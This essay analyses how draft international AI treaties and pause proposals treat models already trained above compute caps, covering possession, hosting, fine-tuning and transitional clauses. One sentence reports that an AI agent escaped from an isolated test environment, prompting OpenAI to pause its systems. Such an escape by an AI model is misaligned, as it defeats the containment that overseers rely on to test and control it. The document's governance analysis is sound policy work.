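# How draft AI treaties treat models already trained above their limits

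## What a limit on training covers and what it leaves out

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence model. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published several draft treaties built around such caps. The drafts measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a chip performs. One of the best-developed drafts sets the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI had passed that limit by March 2023, when it released GPT-4, and dozens of models now exceed it. A ban on training above the cap stops developers from training more such models, but it does not by itself delete existing ones or stop anyone from using them. Whether a treaty covers existing models depends on which acts it forbids.

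No state has adopted any of these proposals. The 10²⁴ draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of AI smarter than humans. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, says that the political will for the draft does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agrees but adds that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss.

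### Training a model and running it

A modern language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The developer gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Pre-training repeats this over trillions of words and is normally the largest part of training. Post-training is any further training after that, for instance to make the model better at solving problems in steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training an earlier model, V3. Post-training can matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI used less compute on the newer model because it concentrated on post-training a smaller one.

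Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, which does not change its weights. Hosting means running the model on one's own chips so that other people can use it, usually over the internet, without receiving the weights. Some developers keep their weights private and only host their models. Others publish the weights, and everyone who downloads such an open-weight model then has a copy.

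Training a model takes far more computation than producing an answer with it. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a public database of training compute, estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes roughly two FLOP per weight, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training the model therefore took about as much computation as producing 47 billion answers of that length.

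Copying the model costs even less. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B is a file of about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an external hard drive. Sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips have enough memory to run it, and Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. They also calculate that, under fairly optimistic assumptions, those chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP of training. At that speed, training the model from scratch would take about 76 years. Developers avoid the wait by using many thousands of chips at once, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP at tens of millions of dollars. A training cap therefore restricts the stage that needs the most chips and money, and once a developer has paid for that stage, a well-funded university laboratory can do the rest.

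### How training compute is counted

Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out the two main ways to count the operations used in training. The first multiplies six by the number of weights and by the number of tokens in the training data. (The six comes from two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments.) For Llama 3.1 405B, with about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives the 3.8 × 10²⁵ above. The second multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, by the time they ran, and by the share of top speed they achieved, typically 30 to 50 percent. Many developers disclose too little for either method, so the estimates can be rough. Epoch AI treats its best figures as accurate to within a factor of three and its most speculative ones, including GPT-4's, only to within a factor of about 30. Drafters still use this measure because a developer can state the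 planned FLOP before training starts. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that confidently in advance. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, although this link weakens over time because better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year.

### The acts a treaty can restrict

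A model passes through several hands and several uses, and a treaty can forbid any of these acts while allowing the others:

- starting a training run that would produce a new model;
- modifying an existing model, by post-training or by any other change to its weights;
- holding the weights, even on a disk that nobody opens;
- running the model for one's own purposes;
- hosting it for other people;
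- transferring a copy to someone else, or publishing the weights for everyone.

Arms control already makes distinctions of this kind. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans states from using such lasers in war or transferring them. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent and point out that it does not ban building or testing the lasers.

Suppose a treaty contained this invented clause: "No Party shall *train*, or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to *train*, an AI model whose training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP." Suppose also that a university had downloaded Llama 3.1 405B the year before. The versions of the clause in the table differ only in the italicized verb.

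| Verb in the clause | What the university must stop doing | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| train | Training any new model above the line; perhaps also fine-tuning its Llama copy | Keep, run, host and share the copy |
| modify | Fine-tuning the copy, even briefly on a few chips | Keep, run, host and share it unchanged |
| possess | Keeping the copy, backups included | Use the model through a host abroad |
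| run | All use, including safety research on its outputs | Keep the file and pass it on |
| host for others | Opening the model to outside users | Use it freely in its own laboratories |
| transfer or publish | Sending the file to a partner or uploading it | Keep, run, modify and host it |

The first row includes "perhaps" because the clause caps the compute of the *model*, not of a single training run. Llama 3.1 405B already exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, so on a strict reading even a few hours of fine-tuning counts as training a model above the cap. If the clause instead used the wording "conduct a training run exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP", the fine-tuning would clearly be legal, but developers could pass the cap by splitting training into smaller runs. For example, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so three further runs of the same size would bring it to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP without any single run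 exceeding 10²⁵.

The common verbs "develop" and "deploy" are even more ambiguous. "Develop" may or may not include post-training a model that someone else built, and "deploy" may mean any use or only public release. A draft that relies on these verbs needs to define them.

### How many models are already above the line

The lower the cap, the more existing models are above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported at least 324 models likely to be above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI gives about 30 models above that threshold as of 2025, and Epoch AI names 33, with another 22 that it could not rule out.

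That list runs only to mid-2025, so the figure is now higher. Developers announced about two models a month above 10²⁵ FLOP during 2024, according to Epoch AI. If they kept up that pace, the total passed 60 before the end of 2026. It may well have risen faster. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a range of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. Above 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80.

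In these figures, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, because R1 came out of post-training, and does not count the many fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B separately. If a treaty counted each variant, its list would be much longer. The figures also don't show how many copies of each model exist, which nobody knows for open-weight models.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, is probably larger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations.

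| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10²⁴ | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 | Scher and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 | Scher and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 | Epoch AI |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | just under 10²⁷ | almost 1,000 | New York Times, via Parekh |

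A high cap would leave few existing models above it, but strong models can fall below it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the company's chief science officer, cited in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A cap at that level would have permitted those models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes post-training and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's very largest models may have used more.

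### When a treaty starts to bind

An existing model is one whose training finished before a set date. In treaties the natural date is entry into force, the day the text begins to bind the states that have joined. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a state for acts completed before that day, such as a finished training run, unless the parties intended otherwise. Possession and use of the weights continue after entry into force, so a ban on possession would apply to existing models immediately unless the treaty made an exception.

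Drafters deal with models trained before a limit takes effect through a transitional clause, which sets out how a new rule applies to things that already exist. Such a clause can exempt old models permanently, give their owners a deadline to comply (as the EU's AI Act does for models already on its market), or order the owners to give them up. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons but did not restrict warheads already in the arsenals, much as a cap on training alone would not restrict old models. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did apply to existing weapons, and listed by name the warships each navy had to scrap.

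A treaty can enter into force years after states sign it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START nuclear arms treaty in 1991, but it didn't enter into force until 1994. Even then, duties may apply in stages. According to the European Commission, the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but some parts apply only from August 2026 or August 2027. Delay matters more for AI than it did for warships because the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, if a treaty took effect three years after signing and there was no interim limit, the largest model at that point would have used about 125 times as much training compute as the largest model at signing.

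## Calls to pause or halt AI development

The first of these proposals, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), avoided the wait between signing and entry into force by appealing directly to companies to stop at once. The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, who now number more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months the training" of systems more powerful than GPT-4. If the laboratories did not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

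### An existing model as the line

The letter restricts training, and GPT-4 had finished training, so OpenAI could go on running it, selling access to it and building products on it. The signatories welcomed this and looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had and adapt to them. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) ruled out any ban on using systems already on the market. The letter mentions copies of existing models only once, when it includes tools for tracking leaked models in a list of things governments should build.

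Defining the limit as GPT-4 makes the demand easy to understand but hard to apply. When critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute answered that total training compute was a good proxy, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it did not specify one. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is so rough that the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the true figure were at the top of that range, the pause would have allowed even Grok 4 to be trained.

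Post-training is a second difficulty. The letter's signatories wanted developers to spend the pause making current systems more accurate, safer and more trustworthy, which in practice means training them further. But a more accurate GPT-4 is arguably more powerful than the original, and the signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. This probably seemed a quibble in 2023, but it became a real gap once developers relied more on post-training, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

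### Shutting down the clusters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none but that the letter asked for too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to track every GPU sold (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models) and to cap the computing power that anyone may use for training. He also wrote, "Shut down all the large GPU clusters," a demand that goes beyond training.

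Yudkowsky describes these clusters as the places where the most powerful AIs are "refined", so his target was evidently training. But companies also host their models on large clusters, and a shutdown in March 2023 would have taken ChatGPT offline for most or all of its users. His proposal would have stopped most use of the strongest existing models as a side effect, but nothing in the article forbids holding weights, publishing them, or running a model on a small number of chips. That mattered little when the best open-weight models were far behind GPT-4. Today Llama 3.1 405B can run on sixteen H100s, which few people would call a large cluster.

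The cap on training would also fall over time, to make up for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two to hold ability constant. After each reduction, some models that developers had trained legally the year before would exceed the new cap, and Yudkowsky's article has no transitional clause for them.

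Readers argued mostly about enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter compared the proposal to Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Another called it insane for anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 20 percent. The threat of airstrikes suits a ban on clusters much better than a ban on models, because copies of a model may exist in any number of countries.

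### PauseAI: approval for training and for deployment

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty for all UN member states and an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers would need the agency's approval to deploy a model or to start a new training run for a model above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters (weights), which is very small by current standards.

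A stricter rule applies higher up. States would "only allow training" of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 if someone can guarantee their safety. A system falls under this rule if it meets any one of three criteria:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters;
- its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it;
- its expected capabilities exceed those of GPT-4.

PauseAI (2025) dropped the comparison with GPT-4 and instead used an expected score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The change makes the criterion testable and covers models that the other two criteria miss. For example, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, is below both numerical limits, but DeepSeek reported an MMLU score of 88.5 percent.

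Both versions of PauseAI's proposal clearly require approval for new deployments, but neither specifies whether a company needs approval to keep hosting a model it released before the treaty. States would allow deployment only after a check for dangerous capabilities. The 2025 version calls this check a "pre-deployment evaluation", which suggests that it happens once, before release. On that reading, every model already on the market would stay there. But PauseAI also expects the list of dangerous capabilities to change as AI improves, so a model that was acceptable at release might fail a check against a later list. The proposal gives the agency no explicit power to recall such a model. A recall of an open-weight model would also have to reach everyone who had downloaded a copy.

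The wording is stricter on modifying models than on running them. Both the one-billion and the 10²⁵ thresholds apply to the model rather than the new training run, so fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would need the agency's approval and, because the model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, a guarantee of safety. Taken literally, the text would end most fine-tuning of the largest open-weight models while leaving people free to run them. PauseAI probably did not intend this, since its stated aim is to pause the training of the most powerful systems.

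PauseAI explicitly mentions existing models in one passage, on long-term policy. It says that new ways of running a model could drastically change what existing models can do, and asks governments to consider limiting publication of such methods. Tan raised a related problem in a forum comment, arguing that PauseAI started when developers were mainly scaling up training, but more and more of the gains now come from using more computation on each answer during inference. Limits on publication would only partly deal with this, because a company that discovers a better method could keep it secret and apply it to its own models.

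The newest version, from PauseAI (2026), calls the body the AI Safety Agency and adds a veto. A large enough coalition of countries could block the deployment of a superhuman AI system even if it were safe, or object to the instructions and values its developers had given it. This is much stronger than a safety check, though it concerns systems that nobody has yet released.

PauseAI relies on the chip supply chain for enforcement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a similar plan, a "pause button" that would prevent the training of dangerously powerful systems by restricting access to compute. Its measures include tamper-proof FLOP caps and chip licenses. The stated target is again training, but the same chips also run finished models, so a cap on a chip's total operations would limit inference as well, unless the chip could distinguish it from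 training.

### Bans on superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in autumn 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" but sets no compute threshold. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability. The ban would stay in place until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

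The Statement does not restrict ordinary existing models themselves at any stage, from storage to hosting, but it could still limit what people do with them. Turning an existing model into a superintelligence by post-training would count as developing one, however little compute that step took. In this respect the Statement covers more than a cap on large training runs. However, a developer would have to know before post-training began that the result would be superintelligent, a problem that compute thresholds avoid. MIRI's draft uses such thresholds to prevent superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues describe their halt as preserving access to current, safe applications.

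A bill in the US Congress could cover existing models because of how it defines artificial superintelligence. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would forbid anyone to "develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence. The definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The deployment ban could therefore apply to a finished model before anyone had modified it. How many current models it covers depends on what counts as an easy modification. For open-weight models, the answer may change whenever someone publishes a better post-training method.

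### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in November 2026

By late 2026, AI companies were imposing limits on themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. But he wanted the industry to slow down, and he announced restrictions on three acts.

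| Anthropic's step | Is the model already trained? | What Anthropic may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks, to January | No | Post-train, run and sell the models it has |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | Yes | Use a new model internally and keep selling older ones |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in capabilities research | Yes | Test the model and use it for other work |

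The first step resembles the 2023 letter on a small scale. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the next model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that customers keep access to all of Anthropic's current models. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining some new models and would spend the six weeks post-training them, which would be compatible with the announcement. However, Rojas reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment, which counts against this suspicion.

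The second and third steps restrict models that Anthropic has already trained. The release pause prevents the general public from using these models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the pause as giving safety and security measures time to keep up. The 14-day wait applies to Anthropic's own researchers, and only to work that makes future models more capable.

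Restrictions of this last kind may matter more than they appear to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait for the whole period in which AI takes over AI research, the wait would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The comparison is not quite fair, since the pretraining delay happens once and the 14-day wait recurs with every new model. Still, if the estimates are roughly right, a pause in pretraining achieves little while developers can use their best finished models to prepare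 the next ones.

Amodei wants to turn some of this into law. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Lifland's group expects this to delay full automation of AI research by about two months. The government could also block commercial releases, internal training and internal deployment if the risk to the public were unacceptable. These powers would cover finished but unreleased models. They apply less clearly to models already on sale, since "block" suggests stopping a release in advance.

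OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They called for "evolving limits" and for proof of sufficient safeguards before "progress beyond successive capability thresholds". Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, considered this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

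The measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A tester averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. This average is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction. If testers can obtain an old model's probabilities, they can measure its log-perplexity, unlike its training compute, without any records of how the developer trained it.

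OpenAI's published scores show that the question of existing models would arise immediately. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with recent models below 0.8 and one at about 0.76. If companies agreed on a first limit of 0.80, the model at 0.76 would already be past it. OpenAI could then withdraw the model, keep it but stop improving it, or carry on as before and apply the limit only to its successors. The phrase "progress beyond" fits the last option best, because a finished model makes no further progress. OpenAI also expects the limits to loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, so a model over the limit might become acceptable without being changed.

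Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the proposal's first threshold is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A model that people cannot monitor is just as dangerous whenever its training ended, which suggests that the limit should also cover models already trained. OpenAI has stopped using finished or partly trained models before. In September it paused both training and *testing* of its most capable systems after an AI agent escaped from an isolated test environment. But Constantin noted that the November proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. Proposals that trigger a pause when a model fails its tests also need to specify these things.

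### Whether to stop only new training

The case for stopping only new training is largely practical. The Future of Life Institute stressed that its proposed pause applied only to the very few companies able to train such models. Nobody would have to find and delete copies of existing models, and no hospital or business would lose a tool it already used. A government can also support such a pause without telling voters that they will lose a popular product.

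The main objection is that such a pause protects whoever is ahead. A company with a model above the limit can keep selling it, while the law forbids its rivals to train an equal. Leading states would gain the same advantage over other states. How serious this is depends on where the limit is set. If the limit had been set at GPT-4 in March 2023, every other laboratory could still have caught up with the strongest public model, and the pause would only have stopped them from overtaking it. The objection is stronger against a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP today, because Grok 4 used about 50 times that much.

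Better algorithms would slowly close even that gap. At a threefold improvement per year, a developer who kept to 10²⁵ FLOP could match a model of Grok 4's size after about three and a half years, or later if the pause also slowed research. This worries people who want a halt, because it means that models become more capable under a constant cap. Yudkowsky's falling cap and PauseAI's limit on MMLU scores would both prevent this, but they would also give the countries and companies that trained early a permanent lead unless they gave up their older models.

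The Future of Life Institute, which supports a pause, addressed the opposite worry, that other countries would catch up. It wrote that nobody wins by building uncontrollable AI and that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. The second point tends to support the objection that a pause preserves the leaders' advantage, though a six-month freeze is easier to tolerate than an indefinite one. Yudkowsky wrote that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, which would be hard to demonstrate while American companies went on hosting the strongest models. Turning off the large clusters would be more convincing, but it would give up most of the benefits that a training-only pause is meant to keep.

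Another reply is that the leads are short. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A short lead may not reassure the trailing side if the models are useful for cyberattacks or weapons research. Short leads also explain why companies hesitate to stop alone, since even a six-week delay uses up a good part of such a lead. Altman and Brockman want shared rules for this reason, and PauseAI does not expect any country to pause for long unless others do. Lifland still wants the United States to pause all AI research and development first, to gain time and show China that it is serious about a deal. Under this plan, if China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

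## The 2023 draft treaty that bans possession

A treaty could remove the leaders' advantage by making them give up the models they already have. One draft from 2023 would do this, although its drafters may not have meant it to. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) includes the full text of a 14-article Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. Article II bans possession as well as development and three other acts. However, the paper's abstract describes the main provision as "a ban on the development of AI systems" above a compute threshold, and its summary of Article II also mentions only development.

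### Two thresholds and five acts

Article II(1) obliges each state that joins to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban applies to both civilians and armed forces. A lower limit, the Danger Threshold, starts at 10²¹ FLOP. Between the two thresholds, people may develop and use systems if they show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits.

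Developers had passed 10²⁴ FLOP well before the draft appeared. Epoch AI puts Google's PaLM (April 2022) at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Amazon's Titan (September 2023) at 4.8 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was well above both. Article II(1) has no exception for older models, so all three companies would have had to delete the weights. Today a university with a copy of Llama 3.1 405B would have to do the same, even if its staff used the model only for safety research. The treaty binds states, so each state would be in breach unless it had its own law against possession from the first day.

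The rules for the middle band are much milder for existing models, but they cover far more of them. According to Epoch AI, developers released over 40 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2023 alone, and the Danger Threshold is a hundred times lower. Google's ViT-G/14, an image model from 2021, took 5.8 × 10²² FLOP to train. A business that used it to sort photographs would have to show that it followed the safeguards, because the duty falls on users as well as developers. A business that only stored the model would have no such duty, because Article II(2) does not mention possession.

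Article II(4) prohibits developing and using human-level AI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous systems, whatever their training compute, but it does not prohibit deploying, transferring or possessing them. Suppose that better algorithms let a company build a human-level system with 5 × 10²³ FLOP before the treaty took effect. The company would have to stop using the system but could keep the weights and sell them abroad, while Google would have to delete PaLM, a far weaker model. It is hard to see why anyone would want this result, which suggests that Miotti and Wasil, who define none of the five verbs, did not weigh each one separately.

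The definition of FLOP leaves another gap. Article I counts only 32-bit operations, which are arithmetic on numbers stored with 32 binary digits. Developers now do most training arithmetic with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers because it is faster. Read literally, the definition would exclude much of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and the model might escape the ban. Miotti and Wasil surely meant to count all training compute, and a few words would fix the problem. But under the current wording, a company ordered to delete its best model would have a strong reason to argue for the literal reading.

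### What the other articles do about existing models

Most of the treaty concerns training. It provides no means of getting rid of existing models, so Miotti and Wasil probably did not want states to do so.

| Provision | What it covers | Effect on an existing model above 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| II(1), main ban | Development, deployment, transfer, possession and use | Nobody may keep, run, host or pass it on |
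| II(4), human-level and highly dangerous AI | Development and use | Nobody may use it, if it qualifies |
| II(5), reports to the UN Security Council | Suspected development or use of highly dangerous systems | States need not report stored weights |
| IV, emergency plans | Dangerous training runs and the spread of dangerous models | States could cut off access to a hosted model |
| V, declarations and inspections | Large concentrations of advanced chips | Inspectors do not look for weights |
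| VIII, whistleblowers | Unlawful or dangerous development | Someone who reports a hidden copy has no clear protection |

Under Article V, states declare how many advanced chips they have in large concentrations and where. Inspectors may then check that nobody is using the chips to develop a system above the Moratorium Threshold. States do not have to declare weights, so an inspector could visit every data center in a country without learning who has a copy of GPT-4. When Wasil posted the draft online, one reader pointed out that it never defines "large concentrations". The omission matters more for running models than for training them. A developer who wants to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a reasonable time needs hundreds of chips or more, but sixteen H100s can run Llama 3.1 405B. A definition written with training in mind would miss a cluster of that size.

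Article IV is the only other provision that clearly affects finished models. It requires states to prepare and regularly test plans for stopping a dangerous training run or the spread of a dangerous model. For a finished model, the treaty's example is withdrawing access to its API (application programming interface), through which customers' software sends requests to the model on the developer's machines. *Taking Control* (Miotti 2023), a companion policy paper, proposes that a small government team watch for dangers and raise the alarm if the risk becomes too high. Officials would then tell the developer or its computing provider to stop training the model or withdraw access. They would practice this every few months. In one suggested drill, users have found a way to commit dangerous cyberattacks with ChatGPT, and the government works with OpenAI to take it offline for a few minutes.

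This does not seem to fit a world in which nobody may possess GPT-4, let alone host it for millions of people. However, Miotti places the drill at a national stage, before any treaty exists. Once a treaty exists, states could still use Article IV against a dangerous model below 10²⁴ FLOP, or against one that somebody was hosting illegally. So the two provisions are compatible, but Article IV adds little to a ban on possession. Withdrawing access leaves the weights on the developer's servers, and the article does not require anyone to delete them, even when a state stops a training run just after it has crossed the threshold and keeping the result would be illegal. With an open-weight model, officials have no single connection to cut off.

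The treaty also leaves little time to comply. It enters into force 60 days after the second state ratifies it. If the first two were small countries with no AI industry, little would change at first. A state that joins later has only 30 days after depositing its ratification, so if the United States joined third, it would have a month to outlaw every copy of GPT-4 within its borders. OpenAI could comply in time, since deleting a file takes minutes. Its customers would find this harder, because a hospital or software company that had built a product on GPT-4 would need to find a smaller model, test it and show that it followed the safeguards for the middle band.

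The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the agreements on which Miotti and Wasil drew, has three separate articles on what states must do with what they already own, according to *Article I*, an overview from the OPCW, the organization that implements the convention. States must declare what they have within 30 days of the convention taking effect for them, destroy their chemical weapons, and destroy or convert the factories. The convention allowed ten years for destroying the weapons, and the United States did not finish until 2023. Miotti and Wasil's treaty has no inventory requirement, no order to delete weights and no transition period. A state could infer the duty to delete from the ban on possession, but it would have to invent the procedure itself and might not be able to find all the copies.

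### An agency without models to study

Under Article VI, states would negotiate to create an international agency to verify compliance and adjust both thresholds. The agency would also research "highly powerful" AI systems to learn how to control them. It could lift the Moratorium Threshold if it had compelling evidence that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built and deployed safely. But Article II(1) contains no exception for the agency, so its researchers could not keep a model above 10²⁴ FLOP while looking for this evidence.

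They could still do useful work, because many methods for understanding and controlling models can be tried on small ones first, and small models improve. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the agency could study models of about GPT-4's ability within three years without breaking the ban, unless it had lowered the threshold in the meantime. But it would have no direct evidence about stronger models, and the decision to lift the threshold would depend on that evidence.

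If states wanted an international agency to hold banned models, it would be safer to write an exception into the later agreement that set up the agency. Without one, a lawyer could argue that the ban obliges *states* to prohibit possession and the agency is not a state, but the agency's host country would still have promised to prohibit all civilian and military possession on its territory. Miotti evidently had a similar exception in mind, because *Taking Control* exempts MAGIC, an international laboratory that *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes as the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI.

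The reader who asked about large concentrations also noticed that the treaty lacks this exemption, and thought adding it would be a very bad idea. The reader argued that the reason for a cap is that nobody knows how to build human-level AI safely, so it is equally dangerous whether a company, an army or an international body builds it. In the reader's view, MAGIC should not cross the threshold unless doing so is clearly safe, and if it is, countries will want to cross it for their own projects too.

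This is a good argument against letting the agency train larger models than anyone else, but a much weaker one against letting it keep GPT-4, which the public had already used for months when the draft came out. An exception that let the agency study existing models but not train new ones would answer most of the objection and give the researchers stronger systems to work on. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets states keep small amounts of the banned chemicals for research, medicine and protection.

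### Deliberate ban or borrowed wording

There are good reasons to ban possession deliberately. One is that Article XIII lets a state withdraw with six months' notice. A state that withdrew from a ban on training alone would still have all its old models and could start improving them at once, whereas a ban on possession would leave it to train new ones from scratch, unless it had hidden some copies. Another reason is that a model can turn out to be more dangerous than it seemed. Miotti observes that people regularly discover what AI systems can do long after companies have released them to millions of users, and Article III mentions new prompting techniques as one way dangerous AI could come to need less compute. The preamble also lists human misuse among the risks, and someone who wants to misuse a model needs only a working copy or access to one.

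But there is stronger evidence that Miotti and Wasil took the wording from weapons treaties without thinking much about existing models. In their introduction, they write that the draft adopts principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and an earlier blueprint for an AI treaty. Article IX, in which states promise to negotiate an end to the AI arms race, repeats the NPT's promise about nuclear weapons almost word for word. The withdrawal clause also comes from the NPT, including the "extraordinary events" that a departing state must describe.

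This helps to explain two other provisions that puzzled the same reader. The first is the promise to negotiate. The reader asked what it would involve in practice, and states have argued about the NPT's version for more than fifty years. The second is Article VII, on sharing the benefits of safe AI around the world, which the reader suspected might put some countries off. The NPT contains a similar promise about peaceful nuclear technology, which was part of the bargain for states that gave up the right to nuclear weapons.

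Long lists of forbidden acts are equally common in weapons law. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining, transferring and using chemical weapons. Miotti and Wasil use a similar list again in Article III, where they predict that the "development, acquisition, possession, or use" of dangerous AI will take less computing power over time. The prediction makes sense for development and use but little sense for possession, which takes a disk and no computing power, so they probably included the word because such lists usually do.

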